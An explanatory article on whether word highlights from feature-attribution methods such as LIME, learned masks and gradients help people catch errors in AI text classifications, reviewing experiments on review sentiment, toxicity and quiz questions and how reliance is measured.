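# Whether word highlights help people catch errors in AI text classifications

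## The task, the highlights and how their help is measured

A text classifier is an AI model that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review. Classifiers make mistakes, so when a mistake could have serious consequences, an organisation may have a person read the text, see the AI's answer, and accept or overrule it. Some interfaces add word highlights, which colour the words that pushed the AI toward its answer. Designers hope that seeing the grounds for an answer will help people notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this in controlled experiments on review sentiment, comment toxicity, quiz questions and reading questions.

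An invented beer review reads, "Gorgeous smell, all ripe peach and fresh hops. Then I tasted it. Thin, sour, faintly metallic. Most of the glass went down the sink." The classifier labels it positive, and the interface colours "gorgeous", "ripe peach" and "fresh" in green. A person must then click "accept" or "overrule". The right label is negative, and an attentive reader can spot the mistake from the colours, because every green word describes the smell, while the writer's verdict is about the taste.

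*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the hope that an explanation will help people know when to trust a suggestion and when to doubt it, for example when the explanation doesn't "make sense". But the same green words could also mislead people. Someone reading fast might see "gorgeous" and "ripe peach", accept them as good grounds for "positive", and never read the part about the sink. We can't tell from the highlights alone which happens more often.

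The colours come from feature attribution, any method that scores each part of an input, here each word, by its influence on the AI's output. The highlights on the beer review are one-sided, meaning they mark only the words that favour the answer the AI recommends. Bansal and colleagues called this design Explain-Top-1. Two-sided highlights (their Explain-Top-2) would also mark "thin", "sour" and "metallic" in red, as the words that favour the main rival answer. Researchers call such designs contrastive. Adaptive highlights are one-sided when the AI's confidence score is high and two-sided when it is low. This score is the probability the AI reports for its own answer. It is calibrated if answers with a score of 80%, for example, are right about 80% of the time. For questions of fact, an interface can instead show an evidence passage, which is text from a source document that the reader can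 use to check the answer.

Acceptance means that the person's final answer matches the AI's recommendation, whether or not the person would have reached it alone. Overreliance is accepting AI answers that are wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI answers that are right. Appropriate reliance is accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. These terms all describe behaviour, which *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes from trust, an attitude toward the system as a whole. For example, a person in a hurry may accept answers from a system they distrust.

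Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with the AI's advice. The pair reaches complementary performance when team accuracy is higher than the accuracy of either the person or the AI alone. The person and the AI can each be competent without reaching it together.

### Team accuracy with two labels

Three numbers fix team accuracy when there are only two labels. Let p be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. A final decision is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, since rejecting "positive" leaves only "negative". So

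team accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − w).

Suppose highlights make people more likely to accept the AI's answer, slightly when the answer is right and more so when it is wrong. The figures below are invented, and the comparison group sees the AI's answer without highlights.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (r) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Wrong answers accepted (w) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
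| Team accuracy if the AI is right 84% of the time | 0.820 | 0.829 |
| Team accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Ability to tell right from wrong answers (d′) | 1.03 | 0.95 |

In a thousand reviews, the more accurate AI gets 840 right and 160 wrong. With the highlights, people accept about 25 more of the right answers but reject 16 fewer of the wrong ones, a net gain of nine correct decisions. With the AI that is right half the time, the same change in behaviour adds 15 correct decisions and loses 50. These highlights therefore appear to help when the AI's accuracy is above about 77% and to harm when it is below that, even though the people reading the reviews behave the same way in both cases.

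The last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how well people tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to the spotting of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, took over their approach and treated the acceptance of a right answer as a hit and the acceptance of a wrong one as a false alarm. The theory turns each rate into a z-score, its position on the standard normal curve, and takes the difference:

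d′ = z(r) − z(w).

In the example, this measure is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 without highlights and 1.48 − 0.52 = 0.95 with them. The AI's accuracy does not enter the formula, so the fall is the same whether the AI is right 84% of the time or 50%. The response bias, c = −½[z(r) + z(w)], measures the general readiness to accept, with lower values for people who accept more. It falls from −0.77 to −1.00 with highlights. In this example, the highlights persuade people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and make them slightly worse at telling the two apart.

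Some papers reverse these definitions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), for example, defines a hit as an error that the person corrects and a false alarm as a true statement that the person changes. With two labels, the reversal leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, so readers comparing studies have to check which convention each one uses.

Persuasion is easily mistaken for help because a person who accepts every answer has a team accuracy of p, the AI's own accuracy. Anything that pushes people toward blanket acceptance will therefore raise the accuracy of a group that starts well below the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones accept a share A of the answers, their expected accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·A, which rises steadily with A and never exceeds p. With an AI that is right 70% of the time,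 raising acceptance from 50% to 90% lifts their expected accuracy from 50% to 66%, even though they are no better at catching errors.

Early experiments may have had encouraging results because explanations led people to accept the AI's answers more often. Bansal and colleagues collected earlier studies in which explanations had raised team accuracy, and found that the AI alone would have done better still. In one of them, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. With a gap that wide between people and the AI, almost anything that makes people accept its answers more often will raise their accuracy.

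People can also reach the same accuracy while behaving in opposite ways. Schoeffer and colleagues construct a case in which a person accepts half of an AI's answers at random and is right 50% of the time. One intervention lowers acceptance to 30%, and all the accepted answers are correct. Another raises acceptance to 90%, and all the rejected answers are correct. Both interventions raise accuracy to 60%, but the person catches every AI error after the first and none after the second.

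The worked example is simplified because it holds r and w fixed while the AI's accuracy drops from 84% to 50%. Real people would probably notice so many mistakes and accept the AI's answers less often. Earlier research cited by Schoeffer and colleagues found that people over-rely on highly skilled AI agents and under-rely on less skilled ones. An experiment run at one level of AI accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to r and w at another.

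### More than two labels

With two labels, distrust is enough. A person who merely suspects that the beer review is not positive has no other button to press, and gets the credit for a correct answer. With four possible answers the same suspicion leaves three candidates. The formula then needs one more term, s, the chance that someone who has rejected a wrong answer goes on to pick the right one:

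team accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − w)·s.

Besides reviews, Bansal and colleagues used questions from the Law School Admission Test, an American entrance exam. Each question had four options, and the AI answered 65% of the questions correctly. With that accuracy and the invented rates from before, r = 0.90 and w = 0.60, team accuracy is 0.725 if people always find the right option after rejecting a wrong one. If they guess among the remaining three, it is 0.632, which is worse than the AI alone. To match the AI, they need to find the right option nearly half the time after rejecting a wrong one.

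So a highlight design can make people suspicious without changing their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss their own results, noting that people who disagreed with the AI also had to be able to solve the task. For quiz and reading questions, w alone is therefore not enough to judge the outcome, and a study also has to report how often people ended up with the correct answer.

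### How researchers count reliance

The shares r and w include many cases in which the AI didn't change the person's answer. If someone would have called the beer review positive even without the AI, their final answer still matches the AI's wrong one, so the decision counts as overreliance. Whether it should count is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how the experiment is run.

In a one-step (concurrent) design, the person sees the text and the AI's answer together and decides once. In a two-step (sequential) design, the person answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may switch, so researchers can see directly who changed their mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes for cases where the person and the AI first disagree. A person who was right may keep their answer or switch to the AI's wrong one, and a person who was wrong may switch to the AI's right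 answer or keep their own. According to the paper, researchers cannot infer reliance when the two already agree. The two-step design is also somewhat less realistic. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no independent first judgment, and that a first guess can anchor the second.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure reliance on AI. It covers 22 studies from 2018 onward, selected from 729 search results. Ten take the "traditional" view, which compares the person's final decision with the AI's answer and counts every accepted error as overreliance. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view, which counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. The remaining two study "dominance", meaning whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm.

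The same answers can give very different rates of overreliance, depending on the formula. In a two-step test with 50 reviews, for example, the AI might be wrong on eight. Suppose the person initially makes the same mistake as the AI on two of the eight and is right on the other six, but switches to the AI's answer on three of those six. The final answer matches the AI's error in five of the eight cases, so the traditional rate of overreliance is 62.5%. Counting only the six cases where the person started out right gives 50%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides the three switches by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right. If there were six disagreements of that kind, the rate would be 25%.

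*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) gives three possible tests for too much reliance on an AI. Acceptance might be excessive when its rate exceeds the AI's accuracy, when people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, or when wrong suggestions overturn correct judgments more often than right suggestions fix mistaken ones. In the worked example, where the AI is 84% accurate, people accept about 85% of all answers without highlights and 89% with them. Both groups rely too much on the AI by the first test, but neither does by the second. The third test cannot be applied without knowing what people would have answered alone.

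Berger and colleagues use an unassisted group to fill that gap in one-step experiments, at least on average. For example, if 30% of unassisted people mislabel the beer review as positive, and 58% do so when they see the AI's wrong answer, the AI has in effect swayed 28 of the 70 percentage points it could have swayed, or 40%. Across ten datasets, some two-step and some treated like this, they estimate that people who disagreed with the AI took its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. By this measure, people seem reluctant to change their answers. The acceptance rates in the worked example are much higher because they include all the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

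Berger and colleagues then compared AI advice with and without explanations, using data that included highlighted beer and book reviews. They found no clear overall pattern in d′ or c, though they might have expected explanations to raise d′ and lower c.

Other papers also separate the two quantities. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation, and separate it from the difficulty of telling cases apart. Either can reduce accuracy, and they measure both losses against what a fully rational person would achieve on the same task. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) draws on the same distinction in its study of advice from large language models. If people's only problem is that they accept too few of the AI's classifications, telling them how accurate it is might help as much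 as highlighting words. Highlights are worth adding only if they help people tell correct classifications from wrong ones.

### What a fair test needs

An experiment on highlights needs at least three groups, including one that labels the texts without any help. Without that group, researchers can't tell whether people working with the AI did better than people working alone, or how many of the AI's errors people would have made anyway.

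The second group sees the AI's answer and its confidence score, and the third sees the highlights as well. If researchers compare the third group only with unassisted people, they credit the highlights with whatever the AI's answer contributed. The confidence score belongs in the comparison because most models can produce one easily, and a low score already warns people that the answer may be wrong. For example, a person might recheck a beer review marked "positive, 62%" even without highlights. Bansal and colleagues chose this stronger baseline for such reasons and tested whether highlights add anything to it.

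The test must also contain enough AI errors to measure how well people catch them, and an accurate AI makes few. Bansal and colleagues gave each participant 50 reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, so it made eight mistakes. Each decision on one of those mistakes moves a participant's w by 12.5 percentage points. Some people will accept all eight or none, and a rate of 1 or 0 makes the z-score infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction that adds one half to the count and one to the total, so that zero out of eight becomes 0.5 out of 9, or about 6%. It also advises estimating d′ across several test items.

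Adding participants only partly makes up for having few mistakes to judge. A hundred people judging the same eight mistakes make 800 decisions, but a quirk in two of the reviews can still skew the result. Luck also matters when the test is short. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven of ten decisions and a person accepts seven of its answers at random, the pair beats the AI 18.3% of the time.

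Researchers should report results separately for right and wrong AI answers, so that readers can see r and w and work out the results at a different error rate. If a study reports only overall figures, readers can still recover r and w when there are two labels. If A is the share of all answers accepted, then r = (A + team accuracy − (1 − p)) / 2p, and w can then be calculated from A. Schoeffer and colleagues offer a tool that solves the equivalent equations. This method doesn't work with more than two labels, because a wrong final answer may come from rejecting a right recommendation or from replacing a wrong one with another wrong one.

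Existing studies meet these demands unevenly. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 16 report decision accuracy, 13 report a measure labelled overreliance and eight report one labelled underreliance. Ten report how often people switched from their own wrong answer to the AI's right one, a measure that partly overlaps with underreliance. The review excluded papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so its sample favours studies with fuller measures. Twenty of the 22 use a two-step or multi-step design, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from one-step experiments such as that of Bansal and colleagues. In seven studies, the researchers simulated the AI.

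Motivation is harder to standardise. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy above 90% and a larger one above 95%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn a bonus by copying it. They also picked reviews with unambiguous sentiment, so that it was clear when an answer was wrong. Their participants were crowd workers, and 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined used lay people or crowd workers. A professional moderator who is accountable for each decision might read the whole text regardless of the highlights, or might read only the highlighted words after a thousand comments in one day.

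## How the words to highlight are chosen

In some experiments, researchers used the weights inside a simple model directly to choose which words to highlight. In others, they estimated each word's influence by deleting words from the text, or trained a neural network to select the words. In one study, a person picked the words by hand.

### Weights in a linear model

A linear classifier learns one fixed weight for each word in its vocabulary. To classify a review, it adds the weights of the review's words to a constant and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). Suppose it gives "gorgeous" a weight of +1.4, "fresh" +0.6, "thin" −0.5 and "sour" −0.9, and that the constant and the weights of all other words in the beer review are zero. The total is +0.6, so the classifier labels the review positive with a probability of 65%. A one-sided display colours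 "gorgeous" and "fresh".

The model calculates its answer entirely from these weights, so a reader who saw them could work out that deleting "gorgeous" would lower the total to −0.8 and the probability to 31%. But the model is crude, because it counts "sour" against a beer even when the reviewer loves sour beer. Bansal and colleagues used a linear model in a pilot study with 50 crowd workers in each of three groups. The participants found some of the highlights confusing and asked for better ones.

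For their main experiment, the researchers switched to RoBERTa, a neural language model, and highlighted words with a method called LIME. They chose this pair because human judges consistently ranked it highest among the systems tested. The judges probably favored highlights that looked sensible, whether or not those highlights reflected what the model did.

### LIME: deleting words at random

In a neural network, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so there is no list of weights to read off. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which estimates local weights from the model's outputs alone. It makes thousands of copies of the text, deletes randomly chosen words from each, and records the model's score for every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from the words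 that remain. Formally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g).

Here z is one of the copies, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words it kept, and f(z) is the model's score for the label being explained. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original text grows, and σ sets how fast. The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. An exact solution is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fit their weights by least squares.

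An invented review contains two phrases that matter, "smelled delicious" (A) and "tasted awful" (B). If LIME keeps or deletes each phrase as a unit, it can make only four different copies of the review, and it can use all of them in the fit.

| What the copy contains | Model's positive score | Score from the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| A only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| B only | 0.05 | 0.08 |
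| Neither | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Adding A raises the score by 0.57 when B is present and by 0.45 when it is absent. If all four copies count equally, A gets the average, +0.51. B lowers the score by 0.33 when A is present and by 0.45 when it is absent, so it gets −0.39. The model labels the full review positive, so a one-sided display highlights only "smelled delicious" and leaves out B, which LIME identifies as strong evidence against that label.

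The numbers also depend on choices that the reader never sees. If each deleted phrase halves a copy's weight, the numbers shift slightly, to +0.53 and −0.37. The fit above includes a constant of 0.47, but Ribeiro and colleagues' formula for g has none. Without a constant, the same four scores would give +0.82 and −0.08, and "tasted awful" would hardly seem to matter.

SHAP, a related method, uses Shapley values from game theory, which average a word's effect over all combinations of the other words. With two phrases, it gives the same +0.51 and −0.39. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for text models, notes that SHAP depends on the shortened texts still being valid inputs. LIME has a similar weakness, since a review with half its words missing may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

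A 100-word review has about 10³⁰ possible copies with different words removed, so LIME can try only a tiny random sample, and two runs may highlight different words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty, while Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to it. The highlighting is probably most likely to change for words near the cutoff, where a small change in weight decides whether a word is coloured.

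Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers they had trained to use at most ten words in any review, so they already knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. They also used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group. On a new collection of religious and atheist web pages, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. The highlights exposed a bad model, which is easier than exposing a single bad answer, because a post with "Posting" highlighted may still have the right label.

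### Masks that select words first

LIME explains an existing classifier, whereas a learned mask uses one neural network to select words and a second to classify the text from those words. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2018) uses this approach to find personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. It builds on a 2016 design by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, which trains the selecting network to pick the fewest words that still allow an accurate classification.

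This goal causes problems when a comment contains several insults. If "idiot" is enough to classify the comment as an attack, the goal does not require the network to select "liar" as well. A moderator might then judge the comment too leniently, and a user who sees the highlights as the reason for a deletion might conclude that "liar" was acceptable.

Carton and colleagues therefore added another classifier that sees only the words outside the mask. Training penalises the selecting network whenever this classifier can learn anything from the leftovers, so the network learns to leave no toxic content outside. The full quantity it minimises is

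[f(x, z) − y]² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₁λ₂ Σ|z_t − z_(t−1)| + λ₃[f₂(x, 1 − z) − f₂(x, 0)]².

The comment is x, its true label is y, and the mask z has a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for each other word. The first term is the error of the main classifier f. The next two penalise long selections and scattered ones, which favours a few connected phrases. The last compares what the extra classifier f₂ predicts from the unselected words with what it predicts from no words. The λs set the weight of each penalty.

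A comment with many blanks in its leftover text probably contained an attack, so the blanks alone could reveal the answer. To prevent this, the researchers gave about half the comments the mask of another comment from the opposite end of the toxicity range during training. Without adjustment, the main classifier gives a text with no selected words a score of about 0.5, halfway between attack and no attack. Setting this default to 0.05 improved the model's performance.

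Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, used this model in an experiment with human readers. The "full" version coloured everything in the mask red. The "partial" version coloured only the phrase from which the classifier could predict most accurately. The "keyword" version used a separate linear model, trained on the same comments, and coloured the words that model weighted as most toxic, regardless of context. Because the keywords come from a different model, they may not match the prediction on the screen. All three versions used a single shade of red, so they didn't show how strongly each word influenced the prediction, and they didn't mark words that made a comment seem harmless.

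### Retrieved documents and gradients

Quiz bowl is a trivia game in which players see or hear a question one word at a time and can interrupt to answer. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) paired players with a system that answers by search. It compares the question with Wikipedia pages and old quiz questions, giving more weight to words that are rare across the collection. It then answers with the label of the best-matching document.

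The highlights come from the same search. The search software marks the words in the retrieved document that matter most for the match, and the interface colours those words wherever they appear in the question. In one example, the question and the retrieved text about the Congo River both mention Kisangani and the Lualaba River. Colouring these names lets a player see which clues led to "Congo River" and judge whether they identify it. The colours show why the system found the document, but not which clues would distinguish the Congo from another river.

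In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) replaced the search system with one based on BERT, a neural language model, and chose the highlights from its gradients using a method called HotFlip. A gradient measures how much a tiny change in a model's input would change its output. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method as a way to fool text classifiers. It estimates how much the model's error would grow if one character or word replaced another. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed a classifier's label for a news item from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

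The estimated effect of replacing word a with word b is the gradient for b minus the gradient for a. One forward and one backward run through the model give these estimates for every possible swap, whereas LIME needs thousands of runs. Speed mattered in quiz bowl because the system updated its answer after every four words. The interface coloured each word whose normalised score was above 0.15 and marked the same words in the retrieved evidence.

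The simplest gradient method calculates a gradient for every word in the vocabulary at each position in the text, then combines them into one number per position. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* explains, the usual way of combining them discards the sign. The scores are therefore unsuitable for two-sided highlights, because they can't separate words for an answer from words against it. A word that matters can also have a gradient of zero if small changes to it don't affect the output. Integrated gradients, a later method, averages the gradients at many steps between an empty text and the real one. Its scores keep their signs and add up to the difference in output between the two texts, but the survey reports that how faithfully they reflect a model varies with the task.

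### Words picked by a person

In one version of Bansal and colleagues' review experiment, one of the researchers chose the highlights by hand, reading each review and picking a short, convincing phrase for each label. The AI still supplied the answer and the confidence score. The researchers wanted to know whether the best possible highlights would help more than LIME's.

These phrases carry no information about the model. A human who picks "gorgeous smell" as the best evidence for "positive" would pick it no matter what the model based its answer on. The phrases can show a reader where to look in the review, but not whether the model relied on an irrelevant word such as "Posting".

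### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

The simplest way to get highlights from the large language models of 2025 and 2026 is to ask the model for a label and the exact words that support it. The interface then finds those words in the text and colours them. A designer who wants two-sided highlights can ask for the words that best support each label. Sometimes the model returns a phrase that isn't in the text. Numbering the sentences and asking for the numbers avoids this, but the highlights then cover whole sentences.

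The model writes the quoted words as part of its output, just as it writes the label, and they may not have influenced the label. One check is to delete them and ask the model again. If it still labels the beer review positive without "gorgeous smell", that phrase was not essential to the answer, although another phrase might have been enough by itself.

The older methods still work, within limits. Gradients require access to the model's internals, which companies generally don't give for their closed models. LIME needs only the output, and can use a bare label if the service gives no probability. Ribeiro and colleagues ran it with 5,000 copies in under three seconds on a laptop, but for a simpler kind of model. With a language model, the same run would take 5,000 queries for a single review. Deleting whole sentences takes far fewer. The beer review has four sentences, so 16 copies cover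 every combination. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the label may also vary from one run to the next, so each copy needs several runs to show whether a change in the score comes from the deleted text.

### What the colours leave out

Highlights colour each word separately, as if it affected the score independently of the others. This is nearly accurate for the review that "smelled delicious" but "tasted awful", where the linear fit is off by only 0.03 on each score. The fit is worse for negation. Suppose a model gives a positive score of 0.70 to "not bad", 0.35 to "not" alone, 0.10 to "bad" alone and 0.50 to a text with neither word. The linear fit then assigns +0.225 to "not" and −0.025 to "bad", and is off by about 0.19 on each score. A one-sided display would colour "not" as the reason the review is positive. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may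 have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest measuring the misfit and showing it to the user.

A mask that favours connected phrases might select "not bad" as a whole, and some methods score pairs of words. But many relations between words can't be shown by any highlighting. Bansal and colleagues doubted that highlights could show a contradiction between two statements, so they used short written explanations for the law-school questions.

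Highlights are also less useful when a classification depends on what a comment lacks. If a comment is harmless because it contains no insult, there is no word to highlight. In the 2020 toxicity experiment, about half of the comments were predicted to be nontoxic, and Carton and colleagues note that these would get little or no highlighting. An unhighlighted comment looks the same whether it contains nothing toxic or the model missed an insult. In the second case, the reader needs a warning, but the lack of highlighting suggests that the comment is harmless.

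Even a correct highlight doesn't show why a word counts. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained linear classifiers on Amazon reviews in five product categories, with 200,000 reviews for each. "Problems" favoured a positive label because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" favoured a negative label in reviews of car products because people mention it mostly when a part doesn't fit. "Minutes" was positive for car products, which reviewers said they installed in minutes, but negative for pet products, which reviewers said broke within minutes.

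A reader who sees "problems" coloured as a reason for "positive" could easily take it for a mistake, even though the classifier has learned a real pattern. Readers can also see meaning in highlights that have none. Qu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers highlighted words at random, and participants made up reasons why those words mattered.

To find out whether explanations would help, Qu and colleagues recruited 300 people and gave each of them four puzzling words. Participants had to say which sentiment each word predicted and whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence, and to describe situations in which reviewers might use it that way. One group of 50 had no help. The other five groups, also of 50, saw one or two of these aids:

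- a pie chart showing how many of the training reviews with the word were positive and how many negative
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- typical phrases from reviews of each kind, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes"

Without help, people chose the right sentiment half the time, no better than guessing. The pie chart alone improved their choices but not their ability to describe a fitting situation, and they didn't find it more helpful or trustworthy than having no aid. Example reviews alone improved their descriptions but didn't significantly improve their choices. Typical phrases improved both choices and descriptions. Combining phrases with the pie chart gave the best overall results. It also raised people's ratings of how well they understood the system, but not their confidence in their own judgments.

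The explanations therefore helped people understand what the classifier had learned. This doesn't show whether they would help anyone catch its errors, because participants judged single words and never had to accept or overrule the label of a review. Every word in the test was also strong evidence by design, so an aid that only made people more willing to agree with the AI would have scored well on these judgments. Qu and colleagues warn that the pie chart may have this effect, leading people to accept that a word matters without understanding why.

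## Acceptance of right and wrong answers in review and topic classification

Bansal and colleagues asked crowd workers to label whole reviews with an AI's help, in one experiment on beer reviews and another on Amazon book reviews. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, while others also saw highlights. In both experiments, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Adding highlights did not significantly improve accuracy further.

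### How the review experiment worked

An earlier pilot with beer reviews and a simple linear classifier found a similar pattern. Highlights made no significant difference to participants' overall accuracy. One-sided highlights slightly raised it when the classifier was right and lowered it when the classifier was wrong. But some of these highlights confused participants, so better ones might still have helped.

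For the main experiment, the researchers trained RoBERTa on each set of reviews. Its raw confidence scores were poorly calibrated, a common problem with neural networks, so they corrected them with isotonic regression. This method fits a curve, which never falls as the score rises, to how often the model is right at each score. They then chose 50 reviews from each set, 42 that the model had classified correctly and eight that it had classified incorrectly.

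Workers first had to label at least four of six practice reviews correctly. Around 100 people took part in each group, and everyone with the same set saw the reviews in the same order. The AI appeared as a character called Marvin, shown above the "positive" or "negative" button with the confidence score underneath. One-sided highlights used the colour of the recommended button. After each review, participants learned whether they had been right and saw their accuracy so far.

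Participants earned five cents for each correct answer, with a bonus of 50 cents for passing 90% and a dollar for passing 95%. The smaller bonus required 46 correct answers, so a participant had to correct at least four of the AI's eight mistakes, and more if they also overruled any of its right answers.

### Overall accuracy

| Share of reviews labelled correctly | Beer | Books |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.82 | 0.88 |
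| AI alone | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence score | 0.89 | about 0.90 |
| People with one-sided highlights as well | 0.88 | about 0.91 |

The two approximate figures combine results from several sources. Bansal and colleagues report that showing people the AI's answer and confidence score raised accuracy on book reviews by 2.2% relative to people alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* and reported an accuracy of 0.877 for people alone, so a 2.2% increase gives about 0.90 with the AI's help. Figures from a second reanalysis, by Berger and colleagues, imply that one-sided highlights raised accuracy by about one more percentage point.

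Neither difference between highlights and confidence alone was statistically significant (p = .24 for beer and .22 for books). Highlights could still have an effect, but the beer result suggests that any benefit on those reviews is small. The 95% confidence interval, based on the spread of scores and the group sizes, runs from about 2.6 points worse with highlights to 0.6 points better. On book reviews, a gain of up to about three points remains possible.

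The gain from working with the AI is better established. To test whether it would hold for other reviews of the same kind, Riedl and Weidmann treated the 50 reviews as a sample from a larger population. They estimated that people with the AI beat the better of the two partners by 4.8 points on beer reviews (95% interval 1.0 to 7.2) and by 3.6 points on book reviews (1.0 to 6.6). They pooled everyone who had worked with the AI, with or without highlights, so these estimates don't isolate the effect of highlights.

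The confidence score alone was a good guide to the AI's mistakes. In each set, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident, with scores above about 89%. Its other seven mistakes were all among the 25 less confident answers. If someone accepted every answer in the confident half and judged the other half without the AI, as accurately as unaided people did overall, they would be right on 89% of the beer reviews. The group that saw confidence scores did equally well. The less confident half may also have been harder for people, in which case this approach would do somewhat worse. Highlights could improve on it only by exposing the one confident mistake or by helping people with the less confident half.

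### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

Bansal and colleagues then separated the reviews the AI got right from those it got wrong. On beer reviews, people were more accurate with one-sided highlights than with confidence alone when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. They accepted more of its answers in both cases, and the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out.

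Seeing the AI's answer has a similar effect, even without highlights. Riedl and Weidmann compared people who worked alone with everyone who worked with the AI. Their figures imply the rates below. For people working alone, "accepted" means that their own label matched the AI's.

| | Beer, alone | Beer, with AI | Books, alone | Books, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (r) | 81% | 92% | 89% | 95% |
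| Wrong answers accepted (w) | 14% | 27% | 19% | 30% |
| Ability to tell right from wrong answers (d′) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The AI's advice moved people toward its answer whether it was right or wrong, and d′, roughly estimated from group averages, hardly changed. People's accuracy still rose, because the AI's right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by about five to one. On the beer reviews, the average participant gained 4.7 correct labels where the AI was right and lost 1.1 where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear once its accuracy fell to about 54% on beer reviews or 63% on book reviews.

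People who saw the AI's answer did worse on each of its mistakes than people who didn't. In the analysis that treats the reviews as a sample, the estimated loss was 12.9 points for beer reviews and 10.6 for book reviews, and both intervals exclude zero.

Participants differed widely in how far they followed the AI. Riedl and Weidmann separated this tendency from general skill at the task by checking who did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. People's tendency to follow the AI varied almost as much as their skill on beer reviews, and about half as much as their skill on book reviews. A change in the AI's accuracy could therefore affect two people with the same score differently.

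### The exception on book reviews

When the AI was wrong about a book review, one-sided highlights improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. This is the opposite of the beer result. If it were reliable, it would mean that highlights can help people catch errors.

But the evidence comes from only eight AI mistakes. If the 5% means percentage points, the average participant caught 0.4 more of the eight with highlights. A single review could account for all of this if the share of participants who overruled the AI on it was 40 percentage points higher with highlights. The difference could also be due to chance. People working with the AI caught about 70% of its mistakes on book reviews. At that rate, two groups of 91 people would often differ by several points by chance, and by about five points or more in one comparison in 20. That calculation treats every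 decision as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less, since most people working alone got most of these book reviews right. But people who were shown only confidence scores saw the same mistakes and got the same feedback, so the highlights must also have made the mistakes easier to notice. The AI's mistakes on book reviews also don't seem to have been easier to spot than those on beer reviews. Among the reviews the AI got wrong, Riedl and Weidmann's figures imply that unaided people labelled 81% of the book reviews correctly, compared with 86% of the beer reviews. With only eight reviews, however, one hard case could have lowered the average for books.

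The evidence of harm on beer reviews also comes from eight mistakes, but it has more support. The same pattern appeared in the pilot, which used a different model and different highlights, and on the law-school questions, which used written explanations. It is reasonable to conclude that highlights can make people accept more wrong answers. The book result is too weak to show that highlights can also make people accept fewer.

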